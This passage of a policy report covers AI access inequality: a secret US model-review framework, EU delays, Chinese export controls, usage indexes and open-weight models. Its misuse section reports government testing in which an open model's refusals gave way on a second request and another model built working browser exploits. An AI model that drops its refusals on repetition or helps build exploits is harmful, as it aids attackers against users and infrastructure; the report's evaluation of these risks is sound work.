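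The government finished the framework in August and has kept it secret. The companies at a White House meeting on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the terms, according to Fortune (2026). People briefed on the talks described the contents for Axios' August *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define those abilities or risks. During the government's review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.

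Companies that weren't invited to the preview didn't know what was in the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published. A small developer can ask officials whether its model is covered, but it can't plan around a threshold it isn't allowed to see. The public can also see less than before. In June, Gizmodo relayed a report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it tests.

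On 1 September the legal group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices for information on the framework, its legal basis and the companies taking part (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to disclose these details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new frontier models that autumn, but outsiders can't easily tell whether officials asked for changes first unless a company says so.

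### Delays in Europe

Before June, complaints about governments limiting access were usually about European regulation. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, examined how often such regulation had kept models out. It covered 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap.

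Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Companies never delayed whichever model ranked highest on a general index of ability in the UK, and did so only once in the EU, where the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was released 71 days late. European programmers could use that model through the API from the first day.

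The researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release. (The 68 seem to count the EU and UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26.) The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data, and it affected images, audio and video more than text. The EU and UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so the researchers attribute the EU's higher figure to tougher enforcement and slower guidance. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

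The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and regulators couldn't enforce them until August 2026, after the period ended. The evidence on companies' motives is weak, because a company that isn't ready to launch in Europe may prefer to blame the regulator. The study covers four American companies and two wealthy markets, so it can't show how long people in Kenya or Bangladesh wait for access.

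Delays became rarer over time, and the study found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, though it found several models that only selected organisations could use. The researchers conclude that American security policy may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation. The June directive supports this. In eight years, regulation had delayed Europeans' access to the top-ranked model once, and only to its web version. The directive cut them off from Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

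### China's draft controls

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. Under the draft, described in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The draft therefore regulates where the technology goes, whereas the problem under the June directive was entirely about who used it.

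The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. New open-source exports would need a licence, which exporters could get through a simplified procedure. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A government can stop an open-weight model only before anyone abroad has downloaded it, and even a simplified licence would give Beijing a chance to do so.

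### Security, exclusion and capture

There is a good case for some state control. A developer earns money from each release, so it has a reason to play down a borderline finding, and it lacks an intelligence agency's knowledge of who is planning attacks. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals from an American think tank, estimates that China's AI industry is about seven to eight months behind the American frontier and predicts that adversaries will eventually have models like Mythos. A government that holds a model back for a few weeks can give defenders time to repair some flaws first.

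But the delay helps only if defenders have the model in the meantime, and many of them aren't American. Much of the software that American banks and hospitals run depends on code that people in other countries maintain. Taking Mythos away from foreign partners left flaws in place that attackers could use anywhere. The framework also excludes open models and can do little about models that developers never plan to release. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to disclose any system above the classified threshold, at whatever stage of development. That would include the internal models that insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic describe as hardest to control. At the August meeting, however, officials reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible.

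Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, accepts that frontier models deserve security attention and that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects to how governments and companies decide who gets access. Hurel calls the process securitisation, in which officials present an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may decide it outside ordinary politics. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law, whereas the American threshold is classified.

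Hurel warns that this will exclude other countries, including allies. The events of June support this warning fairly well. The directive targeted foreigners, and Americans regained access to Mythos first. In August, it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

The other warning is about capture, by which Hurel means that a government can shape what AI companies offer because each company bargains with it alone. Anthropic was in a weak position because the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk, after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that an open quarrel with the administration could have disrupted the sale. By the end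 of the dispute, Anthropic had promised staff, computing power and early access. It is hard to say how much of this it conceded under pressure, because it had worked with government testers for nearly two years and describes the promises as partly a continuation of that work. Companies can also gain from a close relationship with government, since being a trusted partner may help them win contracts.

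Hurel recommends shared, published standards for access, with criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as trusted. A company could then point to those standards when officials asked for more. The August framework gave the large developers something like common terms, but nobody else can hold the developers or the government to them.

### How other countries responded

Allied governments said little in public. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France that June, but according to Hurel they didn't discuss the directive. When Axios asked about the secret framework in August, the EU declined to comment and Britain didn't reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Technology and security executives from several countries, however, signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls and handle future AI risk assessments openly.

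Governments and companies put more effort into alternatives. The European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package that includes more European infrastructure for frontier AI, and British companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Plans on this scale take more than a few weeks to prepare, so the directive can't have started them, but it gave their supporters a much better argument.

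Few poorer countries could afford to train a frontier model. Hurel expects them to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and on national models such as Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February. Huawei already markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A ministry that downloads an open Chinese model is safe from a directive like the one of 12 June. If China adopts its draft, though, Beijing may have to approve the next version before the ministry can download it.

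## How unequal is the use of AI, and what explains it?

In most of the world, neither governments nor AI companies bar adults from using AI chatbots, but people in some countries use them many times more than people in others. Anthropic and Microsoft both publish estimates of this difference, based largely on data from their own products. The estimates measure different things and rank some countries very differently.

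### Anthropic's AI Usage Index

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) introduced the AI Usage Index in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They took a random sample of one million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans in August 2025 and divided each country's share of them by its share of the working-age population (ages 15 to 64). A country with 0.4% of the conversations and 2% of the working-age population has an index of 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2, so its people use Claude a fifth as much as they would if use were spread evenly.

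Israel had the highest index of Claude use per working-age person, at 7.0, followed by Singapore at 4.57 and Australia at 4.10. The United States had 3.62, Germany 1.84, Bolivia 0.48, Indonesia 0.36 and Nigeria 0.2. Israel therefore had about 35 times as many conversations per working-age person as Nigeria. India came second in total use, with 7.2% of all conversations against 21.6% for the United States, but its index was only 0.27 because its population is so large.

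The index doesn't quite compare countries with the whole world, presumably because it leaves out China and other places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Dividing India's 7.2% share of use by its index score of 0.27 implies that India has about 27% of the working-age population the index counts, but it has a little under a fifth of the world's.

The index also counts conversations, not people. A country where a few programmers work with Claude all day can score the same as one where many people ask it a question each week. A country whose people prefer ChatGPT or DeepSeek appears to hardly use AI. And because the index is a ratio of shares, every country's score would stay the same if they all doubled their use.

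Figures for small countries are easily distorted. Appel and colleagues put the Seychelles in the lower middle of the ranking, with countries such as Peru and Colombia. When Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis on conversations from November 2025, it dropped the Seychelles because much of the country's traffic was abusive.

### Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a given period. It starts with anonymised usage data from its own software. It then adjusts for how many of each country's devices run that software, how many people are online, and the size of the population.

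Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the share in late 2025 at 24.7% in the Global North, the richer industrial countries, and 14.1% in the Global South. By early 2026, the shares had risen to 27.5% and 15.4%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives Microsoft's figures for the following quarter. The last column of the table shows the North's share divided by the South's.

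| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between the North and the South has grown in percentage points, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide, but the share of users has risen at almost the same rate in both. Over the whole period it rose by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South, and in the latest quarter it grew slightly faster in the South. Because the North started higher, the gap in percentage points widens even when both grow at the same rate. Consistent with this, Anthropic found no evidence that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away between August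 and November 2025.

By Microsoft's figures, roughly two-thirds of the world's AI users live in the South, even though a smaller share of people there use AI. The world average for April to June was 18.8%, much closer to the South's figure than to the North's, which implies that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South.

Israel, which led Anthropic's index, came 13th on Microsoft's list in early 2026, with 38.1%. The United States was 21st, with 31.3%. The United Arab Emirates came first, with 70.1%, and Qatar was in the top ten, although people in the Gulf states use Claude less than their incomes would suggest. The rankings differ partly because Microsoft counts someone who asks one question in three months the same as someone who works with AI all day. A country with many professional programmers, who use Claude heavily, scores higher on Anthropic's measure.

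Neither measure shows which model people use. Microsoft's measure counts someone using a free chatbot that runs a small, old model the same as an engineer with access to Fable 5.2. The gap in the use of frontier models could therefore be much larger than the gap in the table.

### Does income explain the gap?

Appel and colleagues found that 1% more GDP per working-age person goes with about 0.7% more use of Claude per person. At that rate, a country with twice the income of another would have about 1.6 times the use per person (2^0.7), and one with ten times the income would have about five times the use (10^0.7). Income alone accounts for about 71% of the variation between countries in the index, when both are on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic found the same 0.7 figure in the November data.

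The relationship between income and Claude use is strong, but use rises less than proportionally with income, so people in poor countries use more Claude per dollar of income than people in rich ones.

*Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalyses Anthropic's data and argues that a single figure hides differences between groups of countries. Strauss split the 114 countries by income into three groups of 38. Income 1% higher was associated with 0.76% more use in the poorest group, 0.44% more in the middle group and 0.63% more in the richest. The middle group runs from South Africa, with a GDP of $9,273 per working-age person, to Poland, with $38,209. Based on Anthropic's figure, Poland would be expected to use about 2.7 times as much Claude per person as South Africa, compared with about 1.9 times based on Strauss's figure for the middle group.

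The link between income and AI use is weaker in middle-income countries but hasn't disappeared, so Strauss goes too far in concluding that Anthropic's claim "is not true for middle-income countries". Incomes also vary less within an income group than across the whole world, so each group's slope is harder to estimate. When Strauss allowed for differences between the groups, the plausible range for the global figure widened from 0.61–0.77 to 0.33–0.74, which still includes Anthropic's estimate of 0.69.

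Strauss also argues that middle-income countries use AI "beyond what their wealth would predict", but a flatter slope shows only that richer countries within the group have less of an advantage over poorer ones, not whether the group as a whole uses a lot or a little. The middle group also contains a smaller share of humanity than Strauss suggests, because India and Indonesia are in the poorest group and China isn't in the data.

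Strauss points out that Israel uses Claude about three times as much as its income predicts, while the Gulf states use it less than theirs predicts, so something other than income must matter. Income may also be a proxy for other causes. Appel and colleagues suggest several, including internet connections, public trust in AI, awareness of the products, and the number of people in office jobs that Claude can help with. A country can't raise its GDP much in a year or two, but it may be able to change some of these.

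### Language

Language is one of the few possible causes that researchers have tried to separate from income. Models learn from text, and much of the text online is in English and a few other languages. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tested whether people use AI less where the main language has little text online. They grouped 147 economies by how much text a large multilingual collection contains in each economy's dominant language, then compared their AI use using Microsoft's estimates.

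In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries with a low-resource language, compared with 21.3% in other countries. But countries with a low-resource language also tend to be poorer and less connected. Misra and colleagues controlled for GDP per head, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population, giving more weight to comparison countries that resembled those with a low-resource language in these respects. This reduced the gap from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1.

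Misra and colleagues describe this as about 20% lower use, dividing the 2.1-point gap by the roughly 10% of people in these countries who use AI. The shortfall is about 17% if measured against the 12.1% who they estimate would use AI without the disadvantage. The uncertainty in the estimate matters more than the choice of baseline. The 95% confidence interval for the 20% figure runs from 4% to 38%, and two of the four statistical methods they tried gave intervals that just include zero. After weighting, the comparison group had an effective sample size of only about 21 countries.

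Misra and colleagues' classification of countries is also crude. It puts Chad and Benin in the high-resource group, presumably because French is an official language, although many people there mainly speak something else. Côte d'Ivoire, where French is also official, is in the low-resource group. Mistakes like these would usually make a real effect look smaller, and they found similar or larger effects with other classifications. But they didn't control for schooling, so some of the apparent effect of language could come from education. Language probably has a modest effect, but its size is very uncertain.

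The use of AI rose quickly in South Korea and Japan without a comparable jump in income. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan. Microsoft attributes this partly to models getting better at the local languages. On a standard test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, whereas GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but new government policies were also taking effect in Japan, and there is no way to observe how much use would have grown in either country without better models.

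People also adapt how they use AI to the languages it handles well. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories, leaving out anyone with fewer than five conversations to exclude people who had only tried the chatbot once or twice. English was heavily overrepresented among users in Asian and African countries, and languages that models handled badly were especially rare.

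When a model is weak in the local language, people who know English well can use it in English instead. In many countries these are people with more schooling, so the weakness can widen inequality within countries as well as between them. Models have improved a lot since 2024, and some people who switched to English may have gone back to their own languages.

### Paying more for the same words

A model may cost more to use in some languages than in others, even if it answers well in them. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Developers build the tokeniser's vocabulary from sequences of characters that often occur together in a large sample of text. If most of the sample is English, many common English words become single tokens. A word from a language that is rare in the sample has no token of its own, so the tokeniser breaks it into several pieces,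 sometimes into single letters or, in some non-Latin scripts, parts of letters. Developers charge by the token, so the same message can cost more in that language than in English.

Suppose a question with background material takes 1,000 tokens in English and its answer takes 500, while the same texts take three times as many in another language. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, so the exchange costs 2.8 cents in English (0.8 cents for the question and 2 cents for the answer) and 8.4 cents in the other language. The clinic from the first section would pay $360 a month for its chatbot if its patients wrote in English, and $1,080 if they wrote in the other language.

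The factor of three is invented for the example. The real ratio depends on the language and the tokeniser, and developers can reduce it by building the vocabulary from a more varied sample. People who use a free chatbot don't pay by the token, but they may sooner reach any limit the developer sets on how much text they can process. Answers with more tokens also take longer to produce. These disadvantages add to the effect of income, since the languages whose text costs the most to process are often spoken where people can least afford it.

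### Electricity, connections, devices and skills

Many people couldn't use AI even if it were free, because they lack electricity, internet access or basic digital skills. Microsoft reports that 98.1% of people in the Global North have electricity, 90.1% use the internet and 70.1% have basic digital skills. In the Global South the figures are 88.9%, 65.7% and 48.2%.

By a rough calculation, differences in internet access might account for nearly half the gap. In early 2026 the North's rate of AI use was 1.79 times the South's. Dividing each rate by the share of people online gives about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South, a ratio of 1.3. Dividing instead by the share with digital skills lowers the ratio to about 1.2. If the South had the North's share of people online, and its new internet users used AI at the same rate as its present ones, about 21% of its working-age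 people would use AI instead of 15.4%.

The gap would probably close less in practice, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated. Part of the connection between internet access and AI use is also built into the data, because Microsoft uses the share of people online to estimate AI use. The study by Misra and colleagues has the same problem, since it relies on Microsoft's estimates and then controls for internet access.

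Microsoft's comparison doesn't cover devices. A phone is enough for asking a chatbot about a rash, but using an agent to write software or reorganise a set of accounts is much easier on a computer. A household that shares one phone might count as connected even if most of its members rarely get to use it.

### Differences within countries

National averages hide large differences within countries. Anthropic reports that India still had the second-largest share of Claude conversations in November 2025, at 5.8%, behind the United States, but that use there remained concentrated. In the earlier data, coding made up more than half of Indian use, compared with about a third worldwide. India has a large software industry, and its low index averages that industry's engineers with hundreds of millions of people who have never used Claude.

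Studies that Daepp and Slaughter review found similar divisions elsewhere. Younger and better-educated people use AI more, and in the United States use is concentrated in certain cities and is lower in rural regions.

Appel and colleagues used Anthropic's data to calculate a usage index for each American state relative to the national working-age population. The District of Columbia scored 3.82, Utah 3.78 and California 2.13, while the lowest quarter of states, including Alabama and Iowa, scored between 0.21 and 0.42. Income explains less than half of the variation between states. The mix of jobs seems to matter more, since the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in the November data.

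The states seem to be converging quickly, unlike the countries. Anthropic estimated that each state's distance from the national average, on a logarithmic scale, shrank to about 77% of its previous size in three months. If that continued, a state that started with half the average use would reach about 78% of the average after one year and 92% after two. Anthropic estimates that the states could reach equal use within two to five years.

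This extrapolates a long way from a single three-month change. Some states will have had unusually low numbers in August by chance and returned to normal in November, which looks like catching up even if nothing has changed. But the Gini coefficient, a separate measure of inequality between states, also fell from 0.37 to 0.32, which chance errors of this kind wouldn't normally cause. Some convergence is therefore plausible, although its speed is uncertain. Convergence would make sense if internet connections, language and legal access to Claude vary much less between Alabama and California than between Nigeria and Israel.

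### How much AI, and how good?

People who have access to AI still differ widely in how much they get. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which access to AI agents can be unequal: availability (whether someone has an agent at all), quality (how capable the agent is) and quantity (how many agents someone can run). Microsoft's estimates cover only availability, and they do so imperfectly because they count people who use a simple chatbot and have never used an agent.

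The quality of the AI a person can use often depends on what they pay. Free users, subscribers and companies with API accounts can all count as Claude users, but they may have access to different models and very different limits. Anthropic suggests that these differences may help explain why coursework is more common in poorer countries and personal use in richer ones. A student can get help with an essay on a free plan, but a complex software project soon needs more than that plan offers. In data from spring 2026, Anthropic found that 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, ran on its powerful Opus models, compared with 10% of conversations in its chat product and its office agent, Cowork.

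Using AI heavily also costs money. Suppose an agent reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 during a programming task. With Fable 5.2, and without any discounts, the reading costs $16 and the writing $8, for a total of $24. In the data that Strauss used, GDP per working-age person is about $25 a day in South Africa and $105 in Poland, so the task costs nearly a day's output per working-age person in South Africa and less than a quarter of a day's in Poland.

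A large firm might easily afford the $2,400 to run a hundred of these tasks every day. It could also run the same task ten times and keep the best result. If a small firm bidding for the same contract gets only one attempt, the large firm's extra attempts give it an advantage in quality, even though both use the same model. Neither Anthropic's index nor Microsoft's estimates would show this difference between the two firms.

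In Anthropic's spring data, better-paid work took more computing. The company matched each work conversation to the occupation that usually does the task involved. Conversations in the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those in the lowest-paid third. Tasks typical of marketing managers, who earn about $80 an hour, used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those typical of editors, who earn $37. There were large exceptions, however. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens.

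This is weaker evidence of inequality between people than it first appears, because Anthropic matched tasks to occupations and didn't know users' actual jobs or wages. A student who drafts a marketing plan counts as a marketing manager. The type of output also accounts for about 44% of the difference. Building an application takes far more tokens than explaining a concept, so well-paid work may simply require more tokens.

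Firms differ in what they can do with a model as well as in what they can pay for. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of business use through the API was automation, meaning that Claude completed a task with little back-and-forth, compared with about half of use in the chat product. They also found that business customers weren't very sensitive to price and tended to use Claude most for relatively expensive tasks. But they studied only firms that were already paying, so their data leave out any firm that had decided it couldn't afford the API.

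For complex tasks, a model needs the right information about the business, such as past contracts, stock records or customer histories. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms would have to modernise their data and reorganise their work before they could supply it. A hospital chain with searchable records can connect a model to them fairly easily, but a small clinic with paper files has to digitise them before it can do the same. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak data, management and institutions, along with poor electricity and connectivity, as obstacles to adoption in developing economies, and cheaper models would do little to remove them.

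### Does unequal use mean unequal benefit?

Almost all of the evidence above is about use, so it doesn't show whether rich countries are getting most of the benefit. Appel and colleagues warn that AI could increase global inequality if productivity gains are larger in countries that use it more. But Strauss points out that a link between income and use can't by itself show that living standards will diverge. Researchers would also need to know how much a given amount of use raises productivity in each country, which Anthropic didn't estimate.

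In Daepp and Slaughter's data, schooling made up a larger share of AI use in poorer countries, and leisure a larger share in richer ones. (The rank correlations with GDP per head were −0.64 for schooling and 0.69 for leisure, on a scale from −1 to 1.) Anthropic found a similar pattern in its data from November 2025. A teenager in a poor country who uses a chatbot to understand algebra may gain more from ten conversations than someone in a rich country gains from a hundred about films. But the teenager may learn less if the chatbot does the homework, and a count of conversations can't distinguish between the two.

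The two datasets show opposite relationships between income and the share of AI use that is for paid work. Daepp and Slaughter found that this share fell as income rose, while Anthropic found that it increased. The products, users and dates were all different, so either pattern could be real for its own group. It would be unwise to base a theory of who benefits on either one.

Anthropic has some evidence that skilled users get more out of each conversation. It asked Claude to estimate how many years of education someone needs to understand each prompt and each answer. Across countries, the average for prompts correlated strongly with the average for answers (0.925). Anthropic infers that countries with better-educated people may benefit more from AI, even at the same level of use. It also estimated that Claude speeds up tasks by a factor of 9 when the prompt takes a secondary education to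 understand, and by a factor of 12 when it takes a college degree.

But a plainly worded question often deserves a plain answer. A farmer who asks in simple language why the maize leaves are turning yellow, and gets a simple reply, would lower both averages even if that reply was the most useful one. Claude also produced the estimates of time saved, and the company didn't time people doing these tasks with and without it. The gains from skill are plausible, but this evidence for them is indirect.

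People in countries with low use also tend to hand whole tasks over to Claude, whereas those in high-use countries work with it more interactively. Appel and colleagues found this even after controlling for the kinds of task. Delegating could save users more time, or it could lead them to learn less and miss more mistakes.

AI can also help or harm people who don't use it. A patient benefits when a nurse checks a dosage with a chatbot. If an employer replaces a team of translators with a model, the employer counts as the user, but the translators lose their jobs. To measure who gains, researchers would have to compare wages, exam results or health between similar groups with and without access, and include people who don't use AI themselves.

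Low use leaves fewer records of how a model behaves, and so less evidence for assessing its risks. To protect privacy, Anthropic removes groups of conversations from its economic data, such as those about one task in one country, if they come from too few users. It also leaves countries with fewer than 200 conversations out of many of its comparisons. These rules are sensible for an economic study, but a developer who looked for a model's failures in such data could easily miss a mistake that the model made only in a language few users write in. Finding it would require testing the model in that language or asking people who speak it.

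## Can open-weight models and sharing schemes narrow the gap?

Developers can publish a model's weights, countries can build their own models or negotiate access to foreign ones, and companies or rich governments can provide money, computing power or free access. Each of these measures lowers only some of the barriers. A free subscription removes the cost, for example, but the user can still lose access to the model overnight, as Fable's users did in June 2026.

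### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models usually cost less than closed ones, and their developers can't withdraw them once released, but they are somewhat less capable. The table draws on *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress; *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser; and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Raschka (2026). Their indexes use different scales, so only the gaps in time are comparable.

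| Source | What the index measures | Date | Gap in score | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January–May 2026 | 8 points | 4 months |
| Mozilla | General ability (Epoch's index) | 1 September 2026 | 5 points | – |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | – | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability | October 2026 | – | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability (Artificial Analysis's progress index) | 3 December 2026 | 31 points | 93 days |

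Raschka measures how many days earlier a public closed model first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 now had 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only public models, so these figures leave out the stronger models that companies keep for their staff.

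Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is a quarter of Fable 5.2's price, so the clinic from the first section would pay $90 a month instead of $360. In September, according to Mozilla, the best open model scored two points below Fable 5 on another Artificial Analysis index, at 30% of the price.

These scores probably overstate how good open models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores. Some harder tests support this. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 31.5 on rebuilding entire programs, against 65.0 for a commercial rival, according to a Korean summary of its launch, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). Its predecessor, K3, trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, which by the usual Elo formula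 means Fable's answer would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Mozilla published the 92-point gap even though it campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Open-weight models are free to download, but large ones need expensive hardware to run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and need at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single graphics processor (GPU) scored 23 points below. A compressed version of Google's Gemma 4 26B fits on one 16-gigabyte GPU, according to GMI Cloud's *Which GPU clouds support Kimi K2 and the latest open source LLMs*. Epoch AI found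 in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, while 17% said the models weren't good enough. The regional breakdown has no entry for Africa, where costs could matter much more.

Many customers avoid the hardware problem by paying a company to run an open model for them. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open models' share of the tokens passing through Vercel, a service that routes developers' requests to AI models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These developers still depend on a host, but they can switch hosts and keep the same model. That option became useful in August, when DeepSeek raised its price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times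 the old price.

### The dispute over misuse

Nobody can take a downloaded model away from its user, whether that user is a hospital or a criminal. Some of the best evidence for concern comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months.

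The models' safeguards barely slowed the testers down. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task but complied when the testers asked again. Attacks were also cheap. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run bank. But in October Epoch AI reported an experiment on real software. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update, and a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai, which makes GLM, can't ban people who do this on their own computers.

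Defenders of openness value privacy and independence from developers, and AISI acknowledges that some safety research is possible only with the weights. In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions", arguing that restrictions would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Some signatories have a financial interest (Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models), but their point about China is a good one. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, another routing service, were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China, so an American ban on releases would not affect most of them.

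The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models a head start of several months. A water company outside the trusted access programmes gets no head start, because attackers can use an open model as soon as the company can use it to look for flaws.

Developers can try to remove a dangerous ability before release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by taking cybersecurity data out of part of its training. The model's score on the company's own test of writing exploits fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, so most of the ability remained.

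The US government has so far placed few restrictions on open models. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes limits on what public bodies may buy, but no general ban as of October. The secret American testing framework exempts open models, although Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that officials might review them later if their capabilities increase sharply. This exemption is backwards, because no one can recall an open model after its release. The evidence supports testing the most capable open models before release, but gives much less reason to restrict a small model that runs on a laptop, or one that adds little to what attackers can already download.

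### National and regional models

Large companies have little commercial reason to serve some languages well. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. National models apply the same idea on a larger scale.

A consortium of public institutions trained the Swiss model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. That is unusually open, since none of the 16 notable open-weight releases Mozilla examined met the full standard for disclosing training data. Apertus covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. Its larger version has 70 billion weights, and when it came out in September 2025, its general ability roughly matched that of Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024. So it started at least a year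 behind the frontier, much further behind than Kimi is now.

Other projects save money by adapting existing open models. Chile's national AI centre led work on Latam-GPT, which builds on Llama 3.1 and had a reported budget of about $550,000. Singapore's SEA-LION project, which covers 11 Southeast Asian languages, began with small models of its own and later adapted models from Meta, Google and China's Alibaba. SEA-LION is part of a programme with S$70 million in funding, but that sum also pays for research and the training of engineers, so the two budgets aren't comparable. An adapted model can handle local languages and facts better than its base, but it keeps most of the base's weaknesses. Latam-GPT's base, Llama 3.1, came out in July 2024, and few people would now choose it for difficult work.

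Public computing power can help smaller teams. According to the European Commission's *Europe’s Open-Source AI Landscape*, 19 EU-funded "AI Factories" give start-ups and small firms free access to GPUs. As an example of what this can achieve, the Commission cites a language model with 30 billion weights that the Latvian firm Tilde launched in September 2025.

A national model makes sense where existing models fail in a local language, or where a government needs to know what went into the training data, but it is a poor way to match frontier models. Before paying for training, a government can find out fairly cheaply whether it needs its own model by testing current open models in its own languages.

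### Access in exchange for data centres

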